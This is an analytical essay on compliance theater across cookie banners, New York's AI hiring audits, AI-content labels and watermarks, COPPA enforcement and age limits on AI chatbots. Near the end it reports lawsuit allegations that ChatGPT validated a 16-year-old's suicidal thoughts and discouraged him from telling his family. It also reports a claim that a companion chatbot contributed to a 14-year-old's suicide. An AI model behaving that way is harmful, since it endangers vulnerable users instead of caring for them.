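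Hardly anyone makes the informed choice that the law describes, but whether the banner is theater depends on harm, and so on how the site treats people who don't answer. If the site treats silence as refusal, it tracks only about a quarter of these visitors, and the banner reduces risk for most people without their attention. If the site counts closing the banner as consent, it tracks about 93% of them, even though they behave the same way, and the banner is theater.

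A blocking banner covers the page until the visitor chooses, so visitors can't use the page without answering. In Nouwens and colleagues' experiment, people ignored non-blocking banners 3.6 times as often as blocking ones. Those who answered consented at the same rate with both kinds, so blocking probably means more people are tracked. Many of the extra acceptances would be doubtful as consent. Of the 61 people who told Utz and colleagues why they had clicked on a notice, 44 said that it annoyed them and 16 thought the site would not work otherwise.

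The GDPR permits tracking with consent, so it is more natural to read it as targeting only tracking that people have not agreed to, and one can reasonably object to measuring harm by the amount of tracking. If every "yes" on a fair banner counted as consent, a banner that blocks the page until the user chooses would protect people as well as one that doesn't. But the GDPR requires consent to be informed, and a click made to get rid of a banner is not informed consent. A fair banner that leaves the page usable and treats silence as refusal therefore reduces risk, while one that forces a choice protects people who refuse but gets only formal consent from many who accept.

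### The proposal to replace banners

A browser could ask users about cookies once and pass the answer to every site. Browser makers tried this with the Do Not Track signal, but websites had no duty to obey it and generally did not. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed making such signals binding, in a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) summarises the two main articles on cookies. Article 88a would have moved most of the cookie rules into the GDPR, required sites to let users refuse in one click, and stopped sites from asking again for six months after a refusal. Article 88b would have required websites to obey signals from browsers and operating systems.

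The Commission's plan exempted media companies from Article 88b, so it would have kept banners in a sector with a particularly poor record. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a research review, cites a manual inspection of 300 consent notices on news sites that found dark patterns in 297.

The Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, dropped the browser signal from its draft in June 2026. Dachwitz (2026), in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* ("Germany and Google want to save cookie banners"), attributed the change to intensive lobbying. Germany and France had warned that the Commission's plan could hurt the European economy. In September, nineteen organisations asked for the signal to be put back.

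They did not persuade the Council, whose member governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. It deletes both articles and keeps cookie consent in the ePrivacy Directive. It would allow only six purposes without consent, including measuring a site's audience and measuring advertisements matched to the page rather than the reader, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). A site would have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the text, as Rudl reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Germany thought three months was long enough.

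The Council's version would remove some banners, mainly from sites that only count visitors or keep their service secure. It would do little about sites that track people across the web for advertising, whose owners would still design the consent request and benefit when people accept. Someone who regularly visits 50 such sites and always refuses could have to do so 150 times a year, whereas a binding browser signal would have required only one setting. The European Parliament has yet to adopt a position, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Rudl expects it to adopt one in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can begin only after that.

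## Disclosure, labelling and audit duties for AI

Like cookie banner rules, several AI duties require a firm to publish something, such as an audit summary, a label or a notice, and rely on the people who see it to act on it. The oldest is New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144. Most employers published nothing under it, so few produced the equivalent of a deceptive cookie banner.

### New York's hiring audits

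The law applies when an employer uses software built on machine learning or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in hiring or promotion. The employer must hire an auditor who has no financial stake in the employer or the product. The auditor calculates how often the tool advances people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio. If a tool advanced 50 of every 100 male applicants and 35 of every 100 female applicants, the women's impact ratio would be 0.7. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a convention known as the four-fifths rule.

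Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool scores 0.5 can keep using it without breaking this law, provided it posts the result and tells candidates about the tool. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), the theory is that job seekers would make informed choices about where to apply, and employers and vendors would then want fairer tools. Even full compliance would therefore reduce discrimination only indirectly.

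For that study, 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and looked for the required documents from 391 employers, about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%).

These figures do not show how many employers broke the law, because each employer decides whether the law covers it. Software counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a human conclusion. Two employers can buy the same product and only one may owe an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process, which applicants cannot see. An employer may have posted no audit because it does not use such a tool, has never heard of the law, is still looking for an auditor, or has read the results and decided to keep them private. The study's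 term for this is "null compliance", meaning that researchers can count the employers that comply but cannot tell whether the others are breaking the law.

Employers had good reason to stay silent. The fine is at most $1,500 a day, so one unbroken violation costs up to $547,500 a year. If the chance of being caught is 1%, the expected penalty is $5,475, which an employer would weigh against the price of an audit and the risk of its results being used as evidence in a discrimination suit. The penalty would be far higher if each applicant counted as a separate violation, but the law does not specify this. Nearly all the audits that the students found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may not have published them.

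An employer that arranges its hiring process so that its software falls just outside the law's definition is practising avoision, while a covered employer that discloses nothing is evading the law. Neither is engaged in compliance theater, because neither takes a visible step to comply.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the law's definition of covered tools until most companies considered theirs exempt. Auditors also struggled to get data. The law requires the employer to obtain an audit but places no duty on the vendor, which usually runs the tool. The interviewees disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor. In nine of the interviews, auditors called the four-fifths rule a flawed target that they had to address anyway to satisfy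 clients.

Auditors would get more work from a broader law, so their complaints that the current one is too narrow deserve somewhat less weight. But the students' count is what one would expect if the auditors were right.

### What the city did about it

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the first two years of enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law. The Comptroller found the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city hotline never reached the department. One operator told the caller to take the complaint to the employer in question, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC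 Promises Improvements*.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 possible violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how companies posted the results. This suggests that the department's reviews missed problems. All 32 companies had published audits, so they had at least tried to comply, and the comparison doesn't cover employers that published nothing.

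The department replied that it had no evidence of widespread noncompliance, which is weak reassurance because most of the test complaints never reached it. It blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints, accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools. It declined to research why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the possible violations that the Comptroller had identified. *Null Compliance* had described the department as lacking the power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller found that it had this power and rarely used it.

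Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the FTC, became the department's commissioner in early 2026, and the mayor has expanded its budget and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, lists AI-related practices as a key area of scrutiny, alongside pricing and subscriptions, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Levine's AI strategy stresses enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (October 2026). New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how these tools affect employees. It is not clear whether the department will now look for silent employers, which it refused to do a year ago.

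Early confusion was a reasonable explanation for the low count in late 2023, when auditing hiring software was a new trade and the final rules were less than a year old. It is a much weaker explanation after three and a half years. If early confusion was the cause, repeating the students' search should now find far more than 18 audits. The demonstrations the department has promised would be better evidence. If an employer's policy describes the software's ranking as one factor among many, but its recruiters interview only the top 20 candidates, the employer's claim to the exemption is false.

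Other states have taken different lessons from New York, as Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) shows. Since January 2026, Illinois has directly prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. Connecticut will require notices but not audits from October 2027. Its approach resembles a cookie banner more than New York's does, but Connecticut also lets courts consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. Testing may therefore help an employer's defence in Connecticut, whereas publishing a bias test in New York can create legal risk.

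### Labels on AI images and video

Labelling an AI-generated video depends on more than one firm. Article 50 of the EU AI Act now requires the company whose tool made the video to mark the file. The mark may be metadata, which is stored alongside the picture and can include a signed record of the file's origin in an industry format called C2PA, or an invisible watermark in the image itself, such as Google's SynthID. A social media platform then has to look for the mark and show users a label. That step falls mainly under the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, which expects the largest platforms to reduce the risks they create and lists prominent labels as one way to do so.

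*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) tested this chain on 21 September 2026. The researchers used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, then posted them on four platforms. Fifteen of the 17 files carried machine-readable marks. The other two, both from the video company Luma, had only a visible watermark. Tools on the market before August had until 2 December to comply, so this part of the chain was working ahead of the deadline, at least for well-known products.

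The platforms did worse, labelling 36 of 59 uploads. TikTok and YouTube labelled none of the OpenAI files, although these carried several kinds of mark, including the C2PA record that both platforms say they check. Still, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube all did better than in an earlier test by the publication Indicator.

| Platform | Uploads labelled in Indicator's test, published 2026 | Uploads labelled in September 2026 |
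|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |

Some of the improvement may come from the choice of files, since Indicator used only tools from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

Labels were scarcer on posts that users actually see. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts in late August and examined 500 by hand. Among the 400 they had found with search terms such as "war" and "flood", they identified 43 deepfakes, only 14 of which had a platform label. The deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views. Forty-three is a small number. The researchers also counted a post as AI-generated only when the signs were clear, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes.

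Missing marks may explain the gap between 61% of test uploads and 33% of these deepfakes. The test files came straight from the tools with their marks intact. Someone who wants to pass off a fake battle as real can remove the marks, and the platforms themselves strip most of them during uploading, so a copy that a user downloads and reposts may have no marks left to detect. The AI Act's duty to disclose a deepfake also exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity, an exemption that covers a large share of social media users.

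Platforms and creators have some reason not to put much effort into labelling, because several studies reviewed by Rijsbosch and colleagues found that people engage less with content labelled as AI-made. On Instagram, 40% of the labels appeared only in the post's description, a click or two away, much as many cookie banners put the refusal button on a second screen.

Even so, the record here looks more like early implementation problems than New York's does. In an August 2025 study of accounts that automatically post AI content on TikTok, TikTok itself had labelled about 1% of the posts. A year later, platforms rather than creators had applied most of the labels on both TikTok and Instagram. TikTok also writes its own labels into the files that users download, so the technique is available to its rivals. Technical difficulty will therefore be a poor excuse if other platforms are still stripping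 marks a year from now.

### Watermarks in text

Text loses its metadata when someone copies and pastes it, so a watermark has to be in the choice of words. At each step a language model has several acceptable next words. A watermarking system uses a secret key to favour some of them slightly, and a detector with the same key counts how often the favoured words appear. The pattern shows up in a long passage but is faint in computer code or a short factual answer, where the model has little choice of words.

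*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that about 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, had signed the European Commission's voluntary code on marking AI content by August 2026. Google has watermarked text from its Gemini products since 2024. Anthropic announced that every Claude model released after 2 August would watermark its text and that users could not switch this off. Users complained that the watermark would spoil the output, especially code, and might secretly identify them.

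Nemecek and colleagues could not test the companies' systems because no public tool reads their watermarks, so they ran the open-source version of Google's method on two freely available models. For prose, the watermark affected quality no more than changing the random seed did. For code, it lowered one model's correctness by about three percentage points and had no measurable effect on the other's, but the detector did little better than chance. A provider can therefore watermark all its code and formally comply with the duty while leaving readers almost no way to detect the watermark.

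Calling that theater may be unfair, because the Act requires marks to work only as far as technology and cost allow. *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026) notes this limit and describes strong watermarking as impossible against someone determined to remove it. Unmarked software code also seldom deceives anyone as a fake news report can. For prose, it matters whether people outside the company can use the mark. A newspaper editor or election official who suspects that AI wrote a text needs a detector, and the code of practice commits its signatories to provide one.

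Anthropic has promised a public detector. Releasing it with a confidence score that lets researchers measure errors would be good evidence that text watermarking is more than formal compliance, as would releasing matched samples of text with and without the watermark. Nemecek and colleagues warn that without outside verification, watermarking could become an "empty compliance ritual". *Who Gets Flagged?* (2026) reports that neither the EU Act nor China's labelling rules require anyone to test whether detection works equally well across languages and groups, so a company could publish a detector and still leave some people worse off. When OpenAI explained in 2024 why it had not released its own text watermark, it raised a related worry that detection would burden non-native speakers more, since they rely more on AI to help them write.

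### Summaries of training data

Outsiders have even less information for judging the summaries of training data that developers of general-purpose models must publish. Under the European Commission's template, issued in July 2025, developers describe their sources and list the web domains from which they took the most material. The owner of a large website can check the list for its address, but a novelist who wants to know whether a model was trained on a particular book will usually learn little, because the template covers collections and domains, not individual works.

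Nobody outside the developer can compare a training-data summary with the data itself. With cookies, researchers could refuse consent and watch what the website did next, but they have no similar test for these summaries. A missing summary is also weak evidence of anything for now, because developers of older models have until August 2027 to publish one and enforcement began only in August 2026. If a vague first summary became more specific after the AI Office asked questions, that would suggest the developer had initial difficulty complying. It would be easier to establish that a developer was complying only for show if a lawsuit forced it to open its records and they revealed a major source missing from the summary.

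### Declaring a system not high-risk

The EU AI Act gives providers a choice much like the one New York gives employers. A system in a listed use, such as hiring or education, is exempt from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The Act's examples are systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already completed, look for patterns in past decisions, or do preparatory work for an assessment. The provider must document its conclusion and register the system, but no authority has to agree beforehand.

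The Commission wanted to drop the registration step. Parliament and the Council restored it in negotiations over the 2026 amendment, but with less information in each entry, according to the client alert *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment therefore kept the self-exemption, with a less detailed public record of its use. At about the same time, the Commission issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

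Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar at Oxford, has argued that the Act relies too heavily on firms certifying themselves and contains too many exceptions. Critics who call the exemption a loophole object both to this self-assessment and to the vague phrase the exemption depends on, "materially influencing" a decision. That phrase is about as hard to define as "substantially assist", and lawyers will look for readings of both that suit their clients.

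The EU's version is nevertheless tighter in two ways. A provider cannot use the exemption for a system that profiles people, meaning one that uses personal data to evaluate things like their performance at work. Software that ranks job applicants will usually do that. The provider must also register its use of the exemption, so researchers will be able to count and read the exemptions. That would reduce null compliance but not eliminate it, because a provider that decides its product falls outside the listed uses registers nothing.

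There are good reasons to let firms judge whether their own systems are dangerous. A tool that converts CVs into a common format poses little danger, and a government that insisted on approving every such tool would waste its few experts' time. Providers also know what their software does better than an official reading a file. Much of EU product safety law already lets manufacturers certify their own goods, with penalties for false declarations. New York's experience shows that requiring an outside auditor does not solve the problem when nobody agrees on who qualifies and vendors withhold the data. Earlier research that Groves and colleagues cite found that independent audits tended to be better than internal ones. This supports outside checks on dangerous systems, but it does not show that every provider needs an outsider to judge whether its system is dangerous.

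The balance depends on how often authorities check the declarations, and there is no data yet because the duties for listed uses begin in December 2027. Some entries will probably be wrong in the first year, especially if the guidelines arrive late. Honest mistakes should include providers accepting duties they could have avoided as well as providers wrongly claiming exemptions, and they should become rarer as the guidance improves. Deliberate misclassification would show up as a mismatch between what a company registers and what it sells. For example, if a vendor registers its product in the EU database as doing preparatory work but tells customers that it picks the best candidates, the regulator would have strong evidence against it.

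## The exclusion of children under COPPA

A firm that declares its AI system low-risk can escape the EU AI Act's heaviest duties. American websites have long been able to avoid COPPA in a similar way, by declaring that they have no users under 13. In 2011, Facebook's terms barred children under 13, and its sign-up page rejected anyone who entered a younger age. Gmail and YouTube also set a minimum age of 13.

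COPPA does not bar children from any website. A service can admit children under 13 if their parents consent to its use of their data, or if it collects no more than a few narrow exceptions allow. A blanket ban on under-13s is therefore over-gating, because it goes further than the rule requires, unlike a shop's refusal to sell whisky to a ten-year-old, which the law requires. According to *Why Parents Help Their Children Lie to Facebook About Age* (boyd, Hargittai and colleagues, 2011), policymakers did not expect COPPA to significantly hinder young people's online learning.

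A ban that the service barely enforces is harder to classify. It is over-gating for a child who gives a true birth date and loses access, but compliance theater for a child who lies and gets in, because the service then collects that child's data without asking a parent.

### The reward for not knowing

COPPA's actual knowledge test explains why so many services chose this kind of ban. FTC guidance does not require general-audience services to investigate their users' ages, but a service that learns that a visitor is under 13 must get verifiable consent from a parent. *Explaining COPPA* (Rijo, 2026) describes the accepted methods, which include a signed form, a card payment that notifies the account holder, a call with trained staff, and a check of government identification. All of these are burdensome for a free website.

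In an invented example, 1,000 eleven-year-olds try to join a free site, and each child who gets in brings in $10 a year in advertising. Asking parents for consent costs $4 per child, and half of the parents agree. If the site instead bans under-13s and asks only for a birth date, half of the children lie. A proper age check would cost $1 per child and stop 90% of those who lie.

| Policy | Children admitted | Advertising income | Cost | Left over |
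|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask parents for consent | 500, with consent | $5,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| Ban under-13s, ask for a birth date | 500, without consent | $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 |
| Ban under-13s, check ages | 50, without consent | $500 | $1,000 | −$500 |

Banning children under 13 without checking ages is the most profitable policy unless its expected penalty exceeds $4,000. That penalty is usually small, because the site's records list all 500 children as 13 or older. If the site checks ages, it pays for the checks and loses revenue from the users who leave.

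Services aimed at children could not avoid COPPA this way, because the law covers them whether or not they know anyone's age. Some, such as Club Penguin and Neopets, limited their features to make compliance easier or asked parents for consent, often through a credit card. boyd and colleagues cite a study by the Center for Media Education that found that websites collected significantly less data about children within a year or so of the law. COPPA thus seems to have reduced risk on children's sites and led to bans on children elsewhere. The main legal difference between the two groups was whether not knowing a user's age was a defence.

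### Parents who helped their children lie

In July 2011, boyd and colleagues surveyed 1,007 American parents with a child aged 10 to 14 at home. The parents reported that 19% of the 10-year-olds, 32% of the 11-year-olds and 55% of the 12-year-olds had a Facebook account, which each child could get only by giving a false age.

Most of the parents knew that their child had joined Facebook before turning 13, and 68% of those who knew had helped to create the account. Of the parents who helped an underage child sign up, 90% said that Facebook had a minimum age, so ignorance of the limit does not explain why they helped. Among parents who believed there was a minimum age, 35% thought it was only a recommendation.

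Parents also had little idea what the limit was for. When the researchers asked why it existed, parents mentioned adult content, predators and maturity, and only two mentioned privacy. COPPA was meant to give parents control over their children's data, but a parent who entered a false birth year so that a daughter could talk to her grandmother gave up that control without knowing it.

Of the parents surveyed, 89% thought Facebook should have a minimum age, and the average they suggested was 14.9, higher than the actual minimum. Yet 78% could think of circumstances in which they would let their own child join a service before reaching its minimum age, such as for schoolwork or to keep in touch with family. Half would allow it only under supervision.

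The participants came from a volunteer panel, which the researchers weighted to match the population, and parents may not know about every account. A Pew Research survey of children found similar results, with 45% of online 12-year-olds using a social network. The bans did have some effect, though, since use by under-13s was generally higher in European countries where the leading social network had no age limit.

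boyd and colleagues concluded that COPPA had undermined the parents it was meant to help, and they advised legislators to avoid rules based on age. The first conclusion is well supported as far as Facebook goes. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said in 2011 that Facebook kept under-13s out only because of COPPA. The survey does not show how many parents would have used a proper consent form if Facebook had offered one, or how many would have refused once they understood what it did with the data.

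### The YouTube settlement

YouTube also claimed to be a general-audience service, and Google required account holders to be at least 13. But people can watch videos without an account, and channels run by toy companies and cartoon studios clearly attracted young children. YouTube used cookies and similar identifiers to recognise returning viewers and choose which advertisements to show them. These identifiers have counted as personal information under COPPA since 2013.

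Under the COPPA rule, a company that collects data through someone else's child-directed service is liable if it knows that the service is for children, so the FTC and the New York Attorney General did not have to show that YouTube knew the age of any particular viewer. Their evidence of YouTube's knowledge came from its own sales pitches to toy makers. It had told Mattel that it was the leader in reaching children aged 6 to 11 against top television channels, and Hasbro that it was the website children visited most. According to the complaint, it also told an advertising company that it had no users under 13 and so its channels did not need to comply with COPPA.

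On 4 September 2019, Google and YouTube agreed to pay $170 million, with $136 million going to the FTC and $34 million to New York. The FTC's share was by far the largest penalty it had obtained under COPPA. The commissioners approved the settlement 3–2. Two of the majority, Joseph Simons and Christine Wilson, said it was almost certainly better than what the agency would have won in court and gave consumers immediate relief, according to *FTC unveils $170 million YouTube settlement* (Axios, 2019).

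The settlement required YouTube to build a system for channel owners to identify their child-directed videos. Since January 2020, owners have had to mark such videos, or a whole channel, as "made for kids". YouTube added software that checks for signs such as child actors, toys and nursery songs, and the company can overrule the owner. The FTC warned that owners could face a penalty of up to $42,530 for each child-directed video they failed to label.

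YouTube then switched off personalised advertising on every video with the label. Advertisers could still choose a topic or a channel, but could not target viewers by their past behaviour. YouTube also removed comments, notifications of new videos, live chat, end screens promoting other videos, and the option to save a video to a playlist. The changes applied worldwide, to both old and new videos, and to adults and children.

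*COPPAcalypse*, a working paper by Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2024), suggests that some of YouTube's changes may have gone beyond what the law required. COPPA allows a service to use a device identifier without consent for its internal operations, including personalising content, provided that the service does not use it to contact a particular person or build a profile. Ending personalised advertising did reduce risk, but taking playlists away from a parent choosing videos for a toddler looks more like an unnecessary restriction. YouTube may have preferred one blanket setting to a dispute with the FTC over each feature, particularly since video creators bore much of the cost.

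### What happened to children's videos

Johnson and colleagues measured that cost by following 5,066 popular American channels from July 2018 to December 2020 and collecting data on 1.8 million videos. Before the settlement, 697 of the channels had made only children's videos, 597 had made a mixture and 3,772 had made none. The researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. The channels that made no children's videos were the comparison group, so a trend that affected all of YouTube should cancel out.

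After the changes, channels for children released 18% less content than they otherwise would have, and their views fell by 20%, according to the published version of *COPPAcalypse* in *Management Science*. (A summary of the working paper gives 13% for content.) Quality also fell. The share of original videos, as opposed to compilations of old material, dropped by 9%, the share with human-written captions by 28%, and viewers' ratings by 9%. Viewing became more concentrated among the top children's channels.

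The working paper has more detail on who lost. It divided the channels into quarters by their number of subscribers:

| Children's channels | Videos released | Views | New subscriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest quarter | −24.2% | −35.6% | −46.3% |
| Largest quarter | −11.1% | +1.5% (not significant) | +2.1% (no clear change) |

Small channels depend on YouTube's recommendations to find an audience, while large channels are already well known. After January 2020, YouTube had to make those recommendations without personal data. In 2020, 17.5% of the children's channels released no videos, compared with 5.1% of the channels that made no children's videos. Channels that made both children's and other videos could shift toward the other videos, and they cut the share of their output aimed at children by more than a third.

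Creators most likely cut output because they earned less from advertising. YouTube does not publish advertising prices, but one creator gave the researchers figures showing that prices fell 73%, and others who had turned off personalised advertisements before the deadline as a test saw prices fall 60% to 90%. If prices fell that far, an 18% cut in output is modest. Some creators had other income, from merchandise, sponsors or the separate YouTube Kids app, which had never used personalised advertising.

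The comparison with other channels could overstate the gap if advertisers moved their money from children's videos to the comparison group. To test this, the researchers compared the children's channels with similar channels a year earlier and got almost the same estimate for video output. Another complication is the pandemic, which began three months after the changes and raised demand for children's videos while making them harder to film. The sample also probably understates the damage, because it came from a list of top channels drawn up in June 2021, after the worst-hit channels had dropped out of the top ranks.

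The researchers could not separate the effect of losing personalised advertising from the effect of losing playlists, notifications and recommendations. This gap is important for legislators because, if most of the harm to small channels came from the switched-off features, YouTube could have stopped the unlawful tracking without hurting those channels as much.

Related research also found that supply fell, but its evidence on demand is less certain. Johnson and colleagues report that Kircher and Foerderer studied 1,676 educational channels in several English-speaking countries and found that uploads fell by 9.6%. Subscriptions to the less popular channels rose, possibly because the study left out channels that had closed. In a separate study of mobile apps, Kircher and Foerderer found that developers of children's apps invested less after a 2019 ban on targeted advertising. In another paper,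 with Hui, they found that developers also raised the apps' prices.

### The value of the lost tracking

If YouTube's tracking was unlawful, as the FTC alleged, the fall in output is a poor measure of harm, because part of the earlier output depended on income from breaking the law. But the settlement put some of the burden on creators, who now had to classify their own videos and faced penalties for mistakes, although Google had built the advertising system and sold advertisers access to the audience. The tracking may also have continued. In August 2023, Fairplay and the Center for Digital Democracy, two American advocacy groups behind a 2018 complaint to the FTC about YouTube, asked the agency to investigate evidence that children's videos were still carrying personalised advertising.

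Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that they do not estimate the value of the privacy that children gained. They think children's privacy probably has high social value in general, but that the value of banning identifiers tied to a device is uncertain. They also note that watching fewer videos could be good for some children, depending on whether YouTube is harmful and what a child does instead. But educational channels cut their output by about as much as other channels, and captions can help children learn to read.

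The size of the privacy gain depends partly on how much viewing continued. The average children's channel kept about four-fifths of its views, and the largest channels lost no measurable share. Most children's viewing therefore continued under a policy that banned personalised advertising. If YouTube kept to that policy, this was a better outcome than Facebook's, where children under 13 either stayed out or joined with a false age and got no extra protection. YouTube could do this partly because people can watch videos without giving a name or photograph, whereas a social network consists largely of such personal information.

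### Disney's labels

Creators had a reason to leave the label off children's videos, which earned much less with it than without it. In September 2025, the FTC announced that Disney would pay $10 million to settle allegations that it had failed to label some of its YouTube videos as made for kids. According to the complaint, Disney usually set the label for a whole channel and did not correct it for individual videos, so some children's videos were marked as general-audience. YouTube could then collect data from the children who watched them and show targeted advertisements, and Disney earned money from those advertisements.

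Disney may not have meant to mislead anyone. Using one setting for a whole channel saves work, but it mislabels some videos when the channel carries both superhero trailers and cartoons. This was still compliance theater under the definition used here, because the labels were in place and the tracking continued. The fine was small for a company with annual revenue of more than $90 billion.

The settlement requires Disney to review whether each video it posts needs the label. That duty ends if YouTube adopts technology that can determine the ages of all its users, or stops using labels. The FTC was already looking to replace the system it had required in 2019.

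### The amended rule and age checks

The actual knowledge test is in the statute, so the FTC could not abolish it when it revised its rule. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) did little to change the incentive. It formally defined a "mixed audience" service as one that is directed to children but does not target them as its main audience. Such a service may ask visitors their age and apply COPPA only to those who say they are under 13. The question must be neutral, so the form cannot default to an adult age or encourage children to lie. Some commenters wanted stronger checks than a typed-in age, but the FTC said it lacked the evidence to require them.

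The FTC also considered exempting services from being treated as child-directed if they analysed their audiences and found few children. One supporter pointed out that firms could then investigate without fear of producing evidence against themselves. Most commenters on the question opposed the exemption because they worried that firms would manipulate the figures or collect more data from everyone, and the FTC dropped the idea. Those concerns seem a reasonable basis for the decision, but firms still have little to gain from finding out how many of their users are children.

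The new requirement of separate consent for sharing data with third parties protects children whose parents go through the consent process, but it also reduces what sites earn from those children, so sites have less reason to ask parents at all. In the earlier example, suppose half of the consenting parents refuse to let the site share data, and the site earns $4 instead of $10 from each of their children. The site then loses $500 under the consent policy, but still makes $5,000 under the unchecked ban.

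Operators still don't need consent to show ads based only on the page's content if they collect nothing but a device identifier, so a simple game or video site can lawfully earn some ad revenue from children. The FTC also dropped a proposal to bar services from using the exception to encourage children to keep using them, because it would have banned useful reminders along with harmful ones. Johnson and colleagues had thought the proposal might make YouTube's broad shutdown of features a legal requirement.

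Age-checking technology created a legal problem because a tool that estimates age from a photograph collects a child's personal information before any parent has agreed. The 2025 rule contained no exception for this. On 25 February 2026 the FTC issued a policy statement intended to resolve the problem, as described in Cooley's *FTC Issues COPPA Enforcement Discretion Policy to Incentivize Use of Age Verification* (2026). General-audience and mixed-audience services can collect data to check ages without prior parental consent and without facing enforcement if they use the data for nothing else, delete it promptly, keep it secure, tell parents and children what they collect, and choose methods that are likely to be reasonably accurate.

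Julie Dawson of Yoti, which sells age checks, suggested that 2026 might be the year the "actual knowledge" paradox begins to unwind, according to IAPP's *FTC policy statement signals COPPA enforcement flexibility around age verification practices*. That seems optimistic. The FTC's statement makes checking ages legally safer, but a service that discovers a 12-year-old still has to obtain parental consent before collecting anything more. The statement may even increase exclusion, because some states now require certain services to verify ages, and those services can no longer profit from children who lie about their age. If a service finds consent too expensive, it will actually exclude the children it nominally bans. Operators of companion chatbots in California face a similar choice, because their duties to minors also depend on what they know.

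Rijo reports that Google, by contrast, has used machine learning since July 2025 to estimate the ages of American account holders, and turns off personalised advertising for those it judges to be minors. This comes closer to actually reducing risk than a ban does, because young people can keep using the service without targeted ads. Google can afford this because its other users still bring in plenty of advertising money. A small social network that finds a 12-year-old among its members will probably close the account.

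## Age limits and blocked topics in AI services

Character.AI, a service where people talk to AI characters, also set an age limit. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then it would allow them two hours a day and reduce that limit as the date approached, as Fortune (2025) reported. About 10% of its 20 million users were minors, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). They could still make videos and stories with the characters.

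No statute required this. Sixteen days earlier California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had signed SB 243, the companion-chatbot law that took effect in January 2026. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 1119* (2026), the law requires operators to keep the protocol for suicidal users. An operator that knows a user is a minor must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. A company could meet all these duties and still let minors chat for as long as they liked.

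### Lawsuits, publicity and money

Character.AI attributed the change to news reports and regulators' questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". Futurism (2025) noted that the announcement did not mention the lawsuits against the company. In the best-known case, the family of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, alleged that his romantic attachment to a chatbot contributed to his suicide. In May 2025 the judge rejected the company's free-speech defence and let the case proceed as a product liability claim. It has since settled. Families in Texas and Colorado also sued.

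The lawsuits were probably the main reason Character.AI decided to ban children from talking to its chatbots, because they exposed the company to large damages while SB 243 required little. The effect of publicity is hard to separate from that of the lawsuits, since much of the coverage was about the families who sued. The prospect of stricter laws may also have mattered. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) cited both the lawsuits and growing pressure from lawmakers.

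OpenAI faced a similar lawsuit and continued to let teenagers use ChatGPT. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking help from his family. A week after the lawsuit became public, OpenAI announced that parents would be able to link their accounts to their children's, switch off features such as memory, and receive an alert if the system detected that their child was in acute distress.

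In January 2026 OpenAI began predicting ChatGPT users' ages from signs such as the times of day they are active, how long they have had an account and the age they gave when they joined. Since August it has placed users in a separate version if the system judges them to be under 18 or if they give an age from 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes this version, which has break reminders, a study mode that guides pupils through a problem, and stricter rules on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders.

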